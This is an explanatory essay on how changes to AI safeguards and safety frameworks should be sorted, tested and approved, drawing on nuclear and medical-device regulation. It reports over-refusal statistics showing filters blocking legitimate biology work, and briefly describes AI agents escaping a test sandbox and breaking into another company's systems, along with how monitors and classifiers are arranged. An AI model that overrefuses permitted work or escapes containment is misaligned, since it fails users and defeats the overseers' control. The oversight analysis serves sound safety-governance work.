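# Who judges changes to an AI system's safeguards, and how an improvement can be verified

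## What a safety modification is and why it needs a judge

A safety modification is a change to one of an AI system's safeguards, or to the written rule that obliges a developer to have that safeguard. A safeguard is anything that keeps the system from causing harm, from a model's trained habit of declining certain requests to the network barriers around the computers it runs on. Developers frequently replace a filter that blocks too many honest customers, retrain a model after someone finds a way round its refusals, add monitoring after an accident, or rewrite a policy that doesn't suit a new model. They normally present such a change as an improvement, and often it is one. But a change can also weaken protection by mistake, or someone may propose it for that purpose, and readers may not be able to tell these cases apart from the announcement alone.

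### The layers of protection

The innermost layer is training. Developers show a model examples of refusals, or reward it for answers that people rate as acceptable, until it declines harmful requests by itself. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes several such methods and treats their reliability as an open question.

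Developers therefore put filters around the model. A filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the request or the draft answer and labels it as allowed or not. The response to a flag varies. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which cannot give a malicious user as much help.

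A trained refusal and a filter's block look much alike to a user, but different parts of the system produce them. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave 107 biology tasks to sixteen pairings of a model with agent software and recorded which layer refused. For most pairings, the refusals came mainly from the filter. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model declined only 4%, so retraining the model to refuse less would have helped biologists very little.

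Monitoring tracks what a system does over time and raises an alarm when something looks suspicious. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so saving computing power will always be a respectable reason to propose trimming it.

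Access limits determine who can use which abilities. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards than the general public. Containment restricts what a system can reach, which matters most for agents because they act through tools as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes that limit a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and barriers that cut the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems along these lines after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

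Because the layers overlap, a safeguard can't be judged in isolation. A filter that lets some harmful requests through may be tolerable if the model behind it refuses well, but less so if the model has no refusal training. For this reason, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that take part in their own improvement, recommends that developers test an update in the configuration they will deploy, including the system's stored memory and tool permissions. Changes to either can alter the system's behaviour even when the model is unchanged.

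### The rule above the safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests its models for and which safeguards the results require. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks set thresholds. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon, tests each new model for it, and must strengthen protection if the model has it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development.

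All twelve frameworks also provide for their own revision, so a company can lower its protection without changing any filter. Suppose it raises the threshold at which its framework requires a biology filter. The filter still works as well as before, but the company is now free to switch it off for models below the new threshold. Testing the filter cannot reveal this kind of change, so somebody has to read the rule.

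Such changes already happen. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided overall risk did not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026 the company was changing both levels at once. It was rewriting the framework, adding monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

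*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. They left weakenings unmentioned more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). A company can drop a written commitment without becoming less safe in practice if something better has replaced it. Still, a reader who relied on the developers' summaries would have gotten too favorable an impression of the revisions.

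### Who proposes, who tests, who decides

Any safety modification involves a proposer who requests the change, a verifier who tests it, and a decider who approves or rejects it. The safeguard already in use, called the current version, stays in place until the decider approves the proposed replacement, called the candidate. The candidate's makers have to freeze it before testing begins, because if they keep adjusting it, the test results will be for an earlier draft of the candidate.

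One company can do all three jobs, as Anthropic did in its biology update of August 2026. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. They then verified that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons). Biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement does not include a matching figure for harmful requests that the old and new classifiers let through.

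The change may still have been a good one, since the first classifier was deliberately broad and there was plenty to cut. But the company gives outsiders a number for the benefit and only an assurance about the risk, and its customers were waiting for the benefit.

This arrangement can go wrong even when everyone is honest. A team builds a candidate to fix a particular problem, then naturally tests whether the problem has gone away. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a filter in commercial use through successive versions, each of which had to score 95 on the kind of attack that had prompted it. Every version passed, and on one type of political misinformation the score rose from about 22 to 99. But a high score on the targeted problem is weak evidence about everything else, so the developers were right to run general safety benchmarks as well.

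A less obvious problem arises when a team trains twenty candidates and keeps the one with the best score. The choice partly rewards luck, so the winning score tends to overstate how good that candidate is. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore requires an evaluation that is independent of the scores used to pick the winner. A proposer who also verifies and decides can skip that evaluation. They can also choose, after seeing the results, which categories to test and how large a loss to overlook. If the proposer means harm, nobody else is involved who could notice.

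When the jobs are split up, a verifier from elsewhere needs time and a good deal of access to catch up with the people who built the filter, who know it best. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access doesn't give them the final say, which at OpenAI rests with the company's leadership, under the oversight of a board committee.

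### Why people disagree about what counts as better

A filter that blocked every request would miss nothing and be useless, so any measure of protection needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of legitimate requests. Anthropic's first generation of "constitutional" classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, they also raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but the added refusals and costs fell mostly on people who were not attackers.

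In biology, the trade-off between refusing hazardous requests and accepting legitimate ones can be much worse. Wintermute and colleagues tested AI systems on 61 legitimate tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One of the fictional tasks asks for help producing a protein that can be identified as a toxin only by analysing the sequence in an attached file. One legitimate task openly uses the word "toxin", asking for molecules that bind to cobra toxin, which is how work on an antivenom might begin. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Systems that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (the correlation was 0.91), so they seem to have been reacting largely to vocabulary. The researchers argue that refusing the legitimate tasks is stricter than what scientific journals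 already practise, but they do not claim that an ideal system would accept every one.

A higher refusal rate does not show that a safeguard has improved. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) scored models with Youden's J, the rate of refusing what should be refused minus the rate of refusing what should not. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same work on a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use biological target. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on J than its predecessors and was no better at detecting the dual-use requests, though its refusals alone could have suggested an improvement.

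Safety does not always reduce usefulness. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that covered 52 models, found that models can refuse more high-risk biology requests without refusing more across the rest of the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's first classifiers, which refused only 0.05% of real traffic, withstood over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks without a complete defeat, and used a fortieth of the compute of the classifier it was compared with. Better engineering can improve safety, usefulness and efficiency at once, and the verifier has to find out whether a given candidate has done so.

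An update can pass an acceptance check without improving the safeguard. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) examined 79 updates to a safety classifier, all of which had passed such a check. Detection of harmful content rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, while over-blocking rose in 25. The damage was small, with detection falling by about four percentage points at worst and over-blocking never rising by as much as one.

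Averages can also hide a loss in a single category, meaning a group of cases that the verifier tests separately, such as one type of harm or one language. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) addresses candidates that gain in nearly every category but lose in one. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Anthropic's August update helped patients and clinicians, but professional biologists' dual-use work was still diverted to the weaker model. Wintermute and colleagues argue that an assistant open to everyone and a platform for verified scientists should meet different standards, and they see no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. Because that disagreement is about values, more testing will not resolve it, and someone has to decide.

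### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to replace the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Its test set contains both legitimate requests and harmful ones in ten categories.

| | Current filter | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed, each of categories 1 to 9 | 4% | 2% |
| Harmful requests missed, category 10 | 4% | 9% |
| Harmful requests missed, average of the ten | 4.0% | 2.7% |
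| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The proposer has a strong case, because the average miss rate falls by about a third and the filter turns away fewer than half as many honest users. If the company reported only the last two rows, hardly anyone would object.

In category 10, the miss rate more than doubles, to 9%. The average of 2.7% treats the ten categories as equally common, but attackers have no reason to spread their requests evenly. Let *w* be the share of harmful requests that fall in category 10. The candidate then misses 2% + 7% × *w* of all harmful requests. The current filter misses 4%, so the candidate is worse overall when *w* exceeds two sevenths, or about 29%. An attacker who discovers the weakness will send only category 10 requests, and the candidate will miss 9% of them.

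The objection does not settle the question either. Category 10 might contain the least dangerous requests of the ten, or the model behind the filter might refuse nearly all of them anyway. The company could also keep the old filter for that category and use the new one for the rest, if the two can run side by side. The percentages come from a sample of requests, so the true rates may differ from the measured ones.

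Whoever judges this proposal has a series of questions to answer. Their order matters because it is easy to distort an early answer to fit a later one.

1. Is the company changing the filter, the rule that requires it, or both, and how much scrutiny does such a change need?
2. Who has the final say, and what does that person stand to gain from a yes?
3. What did the proposer say beforehand would change, and what was supposed to stay the same?
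4. How large a loss of protection in any one category is acceptable? The decider has to fix this tolerance before seeing the results, since 9% is easier to forgive once one has seen the 2.7%.
5. Does the evidence rule out a larger loss in every category, for the frozen candidate in the setting where it will run?
6. What could the tests have missed, and how quickly would the company notice and restore the old filter?
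7. Could someone have created the weakness in category 10 on purpose?
8. What can the company show to people who have no reason to take its word?

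## Sorting changes by how much approval they need

Some changes to a safeguard need weeks of testing and a decision by senior people, while others need only a note in a log. If a developer sends every change through full review, urgent repairs are delayed and tired reviewers start approving changes without checking them carefully. So someone has to sort the changes first, and four classes are enough. No law uses exactly these four, but each has a counterpart in the rules for nuclear plants, medical devices or AI products.

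| Class | Test | What the proposer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The change touches nothing that a safeguard's decisions depend on, and the old and new versions give the same verdicts on recorded requests | Install it and file a written reason |
| Declared in advance | The decider has already approved a plan covering this kind of change, and the change stays within the plan's limits | Install it and report the test results |
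| Prior approval | Everything else, including any change that might reduce protection in some category | Build and test it, but not use it |
| Emergency | Harm is under way or close, normal approval would take too long, and the change only adds restrictions | Install it at once, under an approval that expires unless the decider reviews it |

Prior approval is the default, so a proposer who can't show that a change belongs in another class has to ask.

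Whether a change is routine depends on what it alters, because nobody knows how much it reduces protection until someone has run the tests. Moving a filter to faster computers might be routine. Retraining the filter never is, however modest the purpose, because retraining can change how it classifies any request. Changes to the safety framework, the tests or these sorting rules aren't routine either.

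Engineers who are confident in a change tend to feel that it needs no approval. US nuclear regulators ran into this confusion with a rule that required approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) dropped the term because people were confusing whether a change was safe with whether the agency needed to review it. A safe change can still need approval, because the review is how people other than the proposer find out that it is safe.

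### The line in nuclear regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a US power plant based on a long report that describes the plant and the analyses showing it to be safe. The company that holds the licence may alter the plant without the NRC's approval unless the change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets one of eight criteria. These criteria are in section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Four cover changes that more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident, or the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another protects the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

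The remaining criterion matters most for AI. A licensee generally needs approval to depart from the method of evaluation it used to show that the plant was safe, even if the plant stays the same. It may adjust parts of the method if the results are conservative or essentially unchanged, but it can't switch to a different method unless the NRC has approved it for that use. An AI developer could make a weak filter look strong by replacing the test set or the model that grades the answers, so those replacements should need prior approval too.

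Security and emergency plans face a stricter test, under which any loss of effectiveness needs approval. Sections 50.54(p) and 50.54(q) set this test for existing plants. The eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* sets it for advanced reactors, as part of the Part 53 rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in March 2026. Under Part 53, a licensee may change its security plan without approval if the change does not decrease the plan's "safeguards effectiveness", and it must report the change within two months. For an emergency plan, it must also keep an analysis demonstrating that effectiveness has not fallen and that the plan still meets the regulations, and it has 30 days to report. The NRC's *Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans* applies the security test to spent fuel storage.

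"Effectiveness" means different things for emergency plans and security plans. An emergency plan loses effectiveness if a change reduces the licensee's capability to perform an emergency planning function. For security plans, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a notice restating the test as one of overall effectiveness, after some confusion and inconsistency among licensees. Under an overall test, a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another.

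The biology filter from the invented example would pass an overall test because its average improves, so the company could install it without asking anyone. It would fail a test applied to each category, because of category 10. AI developers should copy the emergency-plan version, since an attacker can choose the weakest category.

These rules may soon loosen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal, would let licensees use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change evaluation methods on their own if they run an acceptable programme for validating their models and quantifying the uncertainty. Comments on the proposal are due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The commission's *Modernizing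 Security Requirements*, a separate June 2026 proposal, would replace many detailed security rules with performance-based ones and simplify updates to security plans at spent-fuel stores.

Both proposals were probably still pending in October. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, the NRC had just completed a different rule, letting license applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects. The NRC called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the 2025 executive order that demanded the overhaul.

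A more radical idea, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would let plants make any change to their emergency plans without approval and have inspectors check the paperwork later. That might be tolerable for a plan that may never be used, but it would suit a filter badly because attackers may well find a weakness before an inspector does.

### Changes approved before anyone makes them

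Medical software that learns from data needs regular updates, and requiring a full application for each one would discourage makers from fixing known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes its two main parts: a specification of the changes the maker expects to make, and a protocol for making them while keeping the device safe and effective. The plan is accompanied by monitoring of the device in real use. The agency judges the plan once, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new application for each.

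A plan for the biology filter might have the company retrain it every two weeks on newly discovered jailbreaks, using the same training method. It would specify the tests for all ten categories, the tolerance in each, and the result that sends a candidate back for ordinary approval. It would also list changes it doesn't cover, such as adding a new kind of user.

The EU AI Act works similarly for the systems it classes as high-risk, which need a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A later change triggers a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) notes that the Act exempts changes from a system's continued learning if the provider predetermined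 them in the original assessment.

This kind of exemption tempts providers to write very broad plans. For example, "We may retrain the filter to improve its performance" would cover nearly anything. The decider should refuse a plan so broad that no plausible change would fall outside it.

As a model for safeguards, the European test has another gap, because it covers whether the system still complies but not whether it has become worse. A filter that comfortably exceeds the legal minimum could lose much of its protection and still comply. The nuclear rule for emergency plans requires checking both, and AI developers should do the same. The Act's high-risk class also depends on a system's intended purpose, so the filter on a general-purpose assistant may fall outside these provisions.

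Even a change that needs no approval can matter to the people who work with the system. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that users learn over time when to trust a system, and a permitted update can make this knowledge out of date without their noticing. The same may happen inside a developer. Suppose the monitoring team has set its alarms by the number of requests that the filter usually flags. If a retrained filter flags half as many, the team can no longer interpret a low count as it did before. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose, since announcing every update would overwhelm people with notices. For safeguards, a sensible threshold would be any change that alters what a neighbouring layer receives.

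### Why "effectiveness" is harder to measure in AI

Most of the nuclear procedure carries over to AI without much trouble, including the written analysis, the approval for any loss, and the special treatment of evaluation methods. The way it measures a loss is harder to apply to AI. An emergency planning function is a definite capability or resource, so a reviewer can check whether the plant still has the equipment and trained people to perform it. But how well a filter works depends on what people send it, and those who want harmful help will change their requests once the filter changes.

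The measured differences can also be small compared with the noise. With 500 harmful requests in a category, a 4% miss rate means 20 misses and a 5% rate means 25. Another sample of 500 could easily reverse the two filters' ranking.

A change with a narrow purpose can still have broad effects. Usama and Qadir trained language models on updates meant to change behaviour on one declared set of inputs, such as medical questions. With a common fine-tuning method, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared set. They worked mainly with multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not hold for safety filters. But a proposer who says "we only touched the medical part" is describing the training data, so the verifier still has to measure the effect.

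For this reason, a developer can rarely establish "no reduction in effectiveness" just by reading a proposed change. The routine class will be small, and most ordinary changes should go through the class declared in advance, which already has tests and tolerances. If every possible loss had to go to the decider, the system would resemble the old nuclear rule, which required licensees to get approval whenever the probability of an accident "may be increased". In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced that phrase with "more than a minimal increase". An AI developer can also allow small losses, but only under a plan that sets their maximum size in advance.

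Waiting for approval is less of a burden in AI than in a power plant. In 1999, nuclear licensees wanted to start installing big modifications while the NRC was still considering them. The NRC accepted this if the installation and testing did not themselves need approval, but warned that the licensee bore the risk of a refusal. While an AI company waits for approval, it can run a candidate filter alongside the current one on real requests and apply only the current filter's verdicts. It can then gather evidence without exposing anyone to the candidate's mistakes.

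### Who does the sorting

At a nuclear plant, the licensee decides which of its own changes need approval. For each change it makes without approval, it must keep a written evaluation of why none was needed, and it must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The danger is that whoever wants a change can avoid review by classifying it as one that needs no approval. Even an honest team may fail to mention a weakening when under deadline pressure, much as developers did in the framework summaries that Zhu checked.

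The proposer should therefore suggest a class, and somebody outside the project should confirm it before the change is installed. The written reason has to be something a stranger could check, such as "same verdict on all 200,000 recorded requests" rather than "minor cleanup". The verifier should also pick some routine changes at random each month and test them as if they had needed approval. A team that keeps mislabelling its changes can lose the right to suggest a class.

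Part 53 offers a model for these audits. It requires people independent of both security management and the staff who run the security programme to review the programme's contingency plan. They must do this at least once a year or in response to performance indicators and significant changes, and must cover every element at least every 24 months. An AI developer would need much more frequent audits, given that Anthropic rebuilt its biology filter within several weeks.

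Some changes fit more than one class. Inspection guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recognises that several approval processes may apply to a single change. Changes to AI safeguards should follow the strictest process that applies, because otherwise proposers will choose the easiest.

Approval rules also need a default for when the reviewer doesn't answer. Under Part 53, if a licensee asks to reduce its commitments on quality assurance and the NRC doesn't answer, the change counts as accepted after 60 days. This protects licensees from a slow regulator, but it also means that changes can be accepted without review when the agency has too few reviewers. The NRC already faces this shortage: FedScoop reports that one of its commissioners told Congress the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. If no one answers a request to weaken an AI safeguard, the safeguard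 should stay as it is. A proposer who has waited too long can take the request to a more senior decision-maker.

### Emergencies

Staff should be able to strengthen a safeguard immediately, but weakening one should require approval first, because a mistaken block can usually be undone, while dangerous instructions stay with whoever received them. For example, if a prompt that defeats the biology filter starts circulating on a Saturday night, the staff on duty should be able to block the whole topic within minutes and explain the decision on Monday.

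It isn't always obvious which changes strengthen a safeguard. A retrained filter, for example, may stop a new attack but start missing an old one. A workable test is whether the changed system still blocks everything it blocked before. Staff can guarantee this by adding a new blocking rule on top of the existing filter and leaving the filter itself unchanged, but not by retraining the filter.

Nuclear operators have wider latitude. The eCFR allows a licensee to depart from its licence in an emergency when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and the licence offers no suitable alternative. Whether the action is allowed depends on its purpose, so an operator might switch off one protective system to prevent something worse. An AI developer needs this freedom less, because it can usually stop answering a type of request, while every option in a damaged reactor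 may be dangerous.

Sometimes, though, the block itself causes harm. A faulty filter might stop a poison centre from finding out how to treat a patient exposed to a toxin. The company could pass the question to a human expert, or restore an earlier approved version if that version is no weaker elsewhere. If neither works, a decider on call can approve a narrow exception within the hour, so the change still gets prior approval.

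Someone other than the person who wants the change should declare the emergency. US nuclear rules have a separate exception for national security emergencies and leave it to Congress or the President to establish that one exists (eCFR, *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*). Commercial pressure should never count as an emergency. Weakening a safeguard to keep up with a competitor, which OpenAI's framework leaves open, would need prior approval like any other weakening.

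An emergency approval should expire after a short fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless the decider reviews it. Otherwise a temporary block can shut out legitimate users for months because no one remembers to remove it. But when a stronger safeguard expires, the system returns to the weaker version the decider approved earlier, which may still have the hole that caused the emergency. If nobody has held the review or closed the hole by the deadline, the company should take the affected feature offline. That would give people who want the feature available a good reason to hold the review on time.

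### Ten small losses

A tolerance that looks strict for one change can let many changes weaken a safeguard substantially. If a company allows each change to raise a filter's miss rate by up to one percentage point, ten successive changes that use the full allowance will all pass, and the miss rate will go from 4% to 14%.

The miss rate is *m*₀ at the start and *m*ₖ after *k* changes. The rule *m*ₖ − *m*ₖ₋₁ ≤ 1 limits each change to one point, but the total increase, *m*ₖ − *m*₀, can still reach *k* points. A second rule, *m*ₖ − *m*₀ ≤ *T*, limits the total by comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version. If *T* is two points and each change adds one, the first two changes pass and the third goes to the decider. Both rules must hold in each category.

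The nuclear rules have the same problem. Under Section 50.59, licensees compare a change with the safety report "as updated", which, according to the eCFR, includes changes they have already made under the section. Each minimal increase therefore starts where the last one ended, and the increases can add up. This drift is limited because changing a barrier's design limit or a technical specification still requires approval. Most AI safeguards have no such fixed limits unless the developer sets them.

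The company should keep a working copy of the reference version, not just its old scores, because the verifier needs to run it and the candidate on the same new requests. Attack methods change, so a 4% miss rate on last year's attacks is weak evidence of the miss rate on this year's.

Choosing when to move the reference is harder. If it moves with every installed change, it no longer limits the total loss. If it never moves, a filter that has improved from 4% to 2% can worsen to 6% without breaking a two-point limit. Raising the standard after each improvement would prevent that, but might make teams reluctant to install improvements that bind them later. A reasonable compromise is to reset the reference at scheduled reviews, with prior approval. Replacing an AI model needs particular care, because a company that starts afresh with the new one can erase the record of every earlier loss. The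 verifier should compare the complete old system with the complete new one.

Small losses in different layers also compound. Suppose a filter misses 4% of harmful requests, and the model behind it answers 10% of those that get through. If the two fail independently, 0.4% of harmful requests succeed. If each layer gets one percentage point worse, to 5% and 11%, the share that succeeds rises by more than a third, to 0.55%, although each team can truthfully report a loss of one point.

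A proposer can get around the limit by splitting a large loss into changes small enough to pass individually, though comparing against the reference version catches this. A proposer can also bundle a loss with gains that hide it. During the 1999 revision, some commenters asked the NRC to let licensees judge several changes together if one made the others necessary, or if they were all parts of a single project. Judging changes together when one requires the others is sensible for AI too, since a new filter may need a new threshold to work at all. But allowing it for everything in the same project would let a company pair almost any weakening with an unrelated improvement.

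### Three changes sorted

The new biology filter needs prior approval because a new classifier can't be routine, whatever its result for category 10. If the company already had an approved plan for retraining its filters, the candidate might have qualified as declared in advance, but a five-point loss in one category would exceed any sensible limit, so the change would go back to the decider. Keeping the old filter for category 10 would not make the change routine, because the company would need a way to recognise category 10 requests, and that mechanism would itself be a new safeguard that could fail.

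A new system prompt is easier to misjudge. This is the text a developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Editing it takes a minute and involves no training, and most edits concern tone or formatting. But the model processes the prompt with every request, so a line telling it to be "as helpful as possible" could unintentionally weaken refusals. Prompt edits should go in the class of changes declared in advance, under a plan that lets product teams rewrite the text as long as results on a fixed set of refusal tests stay within tolerance. But edits to instructions about safety or tool use need prior approval, even if they look like clarifications.

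The looser filter for vetted users is harder to sort. Only verified scientists will get the extra answers, so protection may not fall at all, but that depends on the vetting working and on nobody stealing or lending an account. The company is replacing part of a filter with an access limit, and only a test of both together can show whether the limit makes up for the looser filter. Creating the programme therefore needs prior approval. After that, admitting another scientist who passes the agreed checks can count as declared in advance, up to a cap on numbers. Accepting a weaker form of identification goes back to the decider. Staff can suspend an account immediately if its activity suggests it was stolen.

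## Choosing who decides inside the company

When a change needs approval, AI developers give the power to refuse it to people inside the company, who know the system and can answer within days. Those people also draw their salaries from the company and often own shares in it. A company can set up the job to reduce the influence of these financial ties, but several of the qualities one would want in a decider conflict with each other.

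### What the job requires

The person who decides whether to approve a safeguard change shouldn't benefit from approving it. In the invented example, the head of the biology product would be a poor choice, because that person is responsible for the product's revenue and the new filter turns away fewer customers. No employee is fully independent, but a company can avoid tying the decider's bonus to sales or launch dates, and it can prevent the product's managers from appointing or dismissing the decider.

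Reporting lines matter too. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* that in July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would involve safety engineers much earlier in decisions about models, products and launches. He has a point, since fixing a filter takes far less work at the design stage than in the week before a launch. But an executive who answers for both research and safety can settle a dispute between them before anyone else hears of it. A company could get most of the benefit by having its safety engineers work closely with the product teams, while keeping the person who decides on safeguard changes further from those teams.

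The decider needs the raw evidence, because someone who sees only the proposer's slides is judging the presentation rather than the change itself. For the biology filter, the decider should read the results for all ten categories and the requests that the candidate missed, and order another test if something looks odd. The decider should also hear from the verifier without the proposer in the room. Outside assessors who work inside the company, as in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, might supply some of this evidence.

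Whoever decides must be able to interpret the raw evidence and recognise, for instance, when the gap between two miss rates is too small to mean anything. Hardly anyone is an expert in classifiers, biology and computer security, so a small panel makes more sense than a single official. Unfortunately, the people who understand a filter best are usually the ones who built it, or their friends. Borrowing experts from unrelated teams for fixed terms is a decent compromise.

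If approval takes a month, teams will start describing their changes as routine. The company should therefore set a deadline, perhaps five working days for an ordinary change, and keep someone on call for urgent ones. A missed deadline must not count as approval. The current version also stays in place when the tests are inconclusive, because the proposer must show that any loss is within the tolerance.

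Under this default, even a filter that is failing badly will stay in place until there is better evidence about its replacement. Emergency restrictions can provide some of the missing protection in the meantime.

Weakening a safeguard should also face a higher bar than strengthening it. A company might accept one approval for a new restriction, but require two approvals and stronger evidence before removing one. This caution can harm the patients and scientists whom a filter wrongly blocks, and they have no say in the decision. Whoever decides should therefore see the over-refusal figures for every strengthening, even a small one.

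Proposers will appeal refusals because they have a product waiting. Almost nobody has as strong a reason to appeal an approval, so the verifier needs a right of appeal too, and the board should reread a few approvals each quarter even if no one has complained. Appeals should rest on the evidence the decider saw. Any new results from the proposer should go back to the decider, because otherwise teams will save their best evidence for a more sympathetic reviewer.

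These arrangements fail if the wrong person controls the decider's rules. A decider who can raise the tolerance can approve almost anything without breaking a rule. A chief executive who can rewrite the decider's mandate, or replace the panel after an awkward refusal, doesn't need to overrule anyone openly. A different body, normally the board, should therefore have to approve changes to the mandate, the membership and the tolerances, and staff should be able to read those changes before they take effect.

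### How much a second approval adds

Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 10% of harmful changes. If a second reviewer, who is equally good and makes mistakes independently, must also approve each change, 1% of harmful changes get through (0.1 × 0.1).

Reviewers in the same company tend to read the same report, though. Suppose that in 5% of harmful changes the shared evidence misleads them both, perhaps because the test set contained hardly any category 10 requests. Each reviewer is still wrong 10% of the time overall. Let *q* be the rate at which a reviewer makes a separate mistake in the other 95% of cases. Then:

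0.05 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 5.3%

Both reviewers pass a harmful change if the shared evidence misleads them, or if they both make a separate mistake:

0.05 + 0.95 × *q*² ≈ 5.3%

The second reviewer cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.3%, whereas a fully independent one would cut it to 1%. A third reviewer who reads the same report lowers it only to about 5.0%, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 5%. Suppose the company instead keeps two reviewers and pays for a separate set of tests, which reduces the shared mistakes to 1% of harmful changes. If each reviewer is still wrong 10% of the time, about 1.8% of harmful changes now get through, so the separate evidence helps much more here than another reviewer would.

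A second approval also blocks good changes. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, get through. Whether the second approval is worthwhile depends on how common harmful proposals are. If 90 of 100 proposals are good and 10 are harmful, one reviewer lets through 81 good changes and one harmful one, while two independent reviewers let through about 73 good changes and, on average, 0.1 harmful ones. The company therefore loses nine good changes for each additional harmful one it stops. If shared evidence misleads both reviewers in 5% of harmful cases, it loses about seventeen.

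Losing seventeen good changes may well be worth it for a filter against biological weapons, especially as the proposer can usually come back a month later with better evidence. It probably isn't worth it for a new restriction that staff can easily reverse, so the second approval should apply mainly to changes that might weaken protection. The 10% figures are invented, and a company would struggle to measure its own because it may never discover that it wrongly approved a change.

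A second reviewer improves these odds only if that reviewer's refusal actually stops the change.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reads one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest others. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

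So the decision requires only one approval, and the group's role is to advise. Its advice may be excellent, and it can seek independent expert opinion on the evidence. But leadership appoints the members and the chair, and members serve one-year terms, so a chief executive who tired of the group's objections could have a different group within a year.

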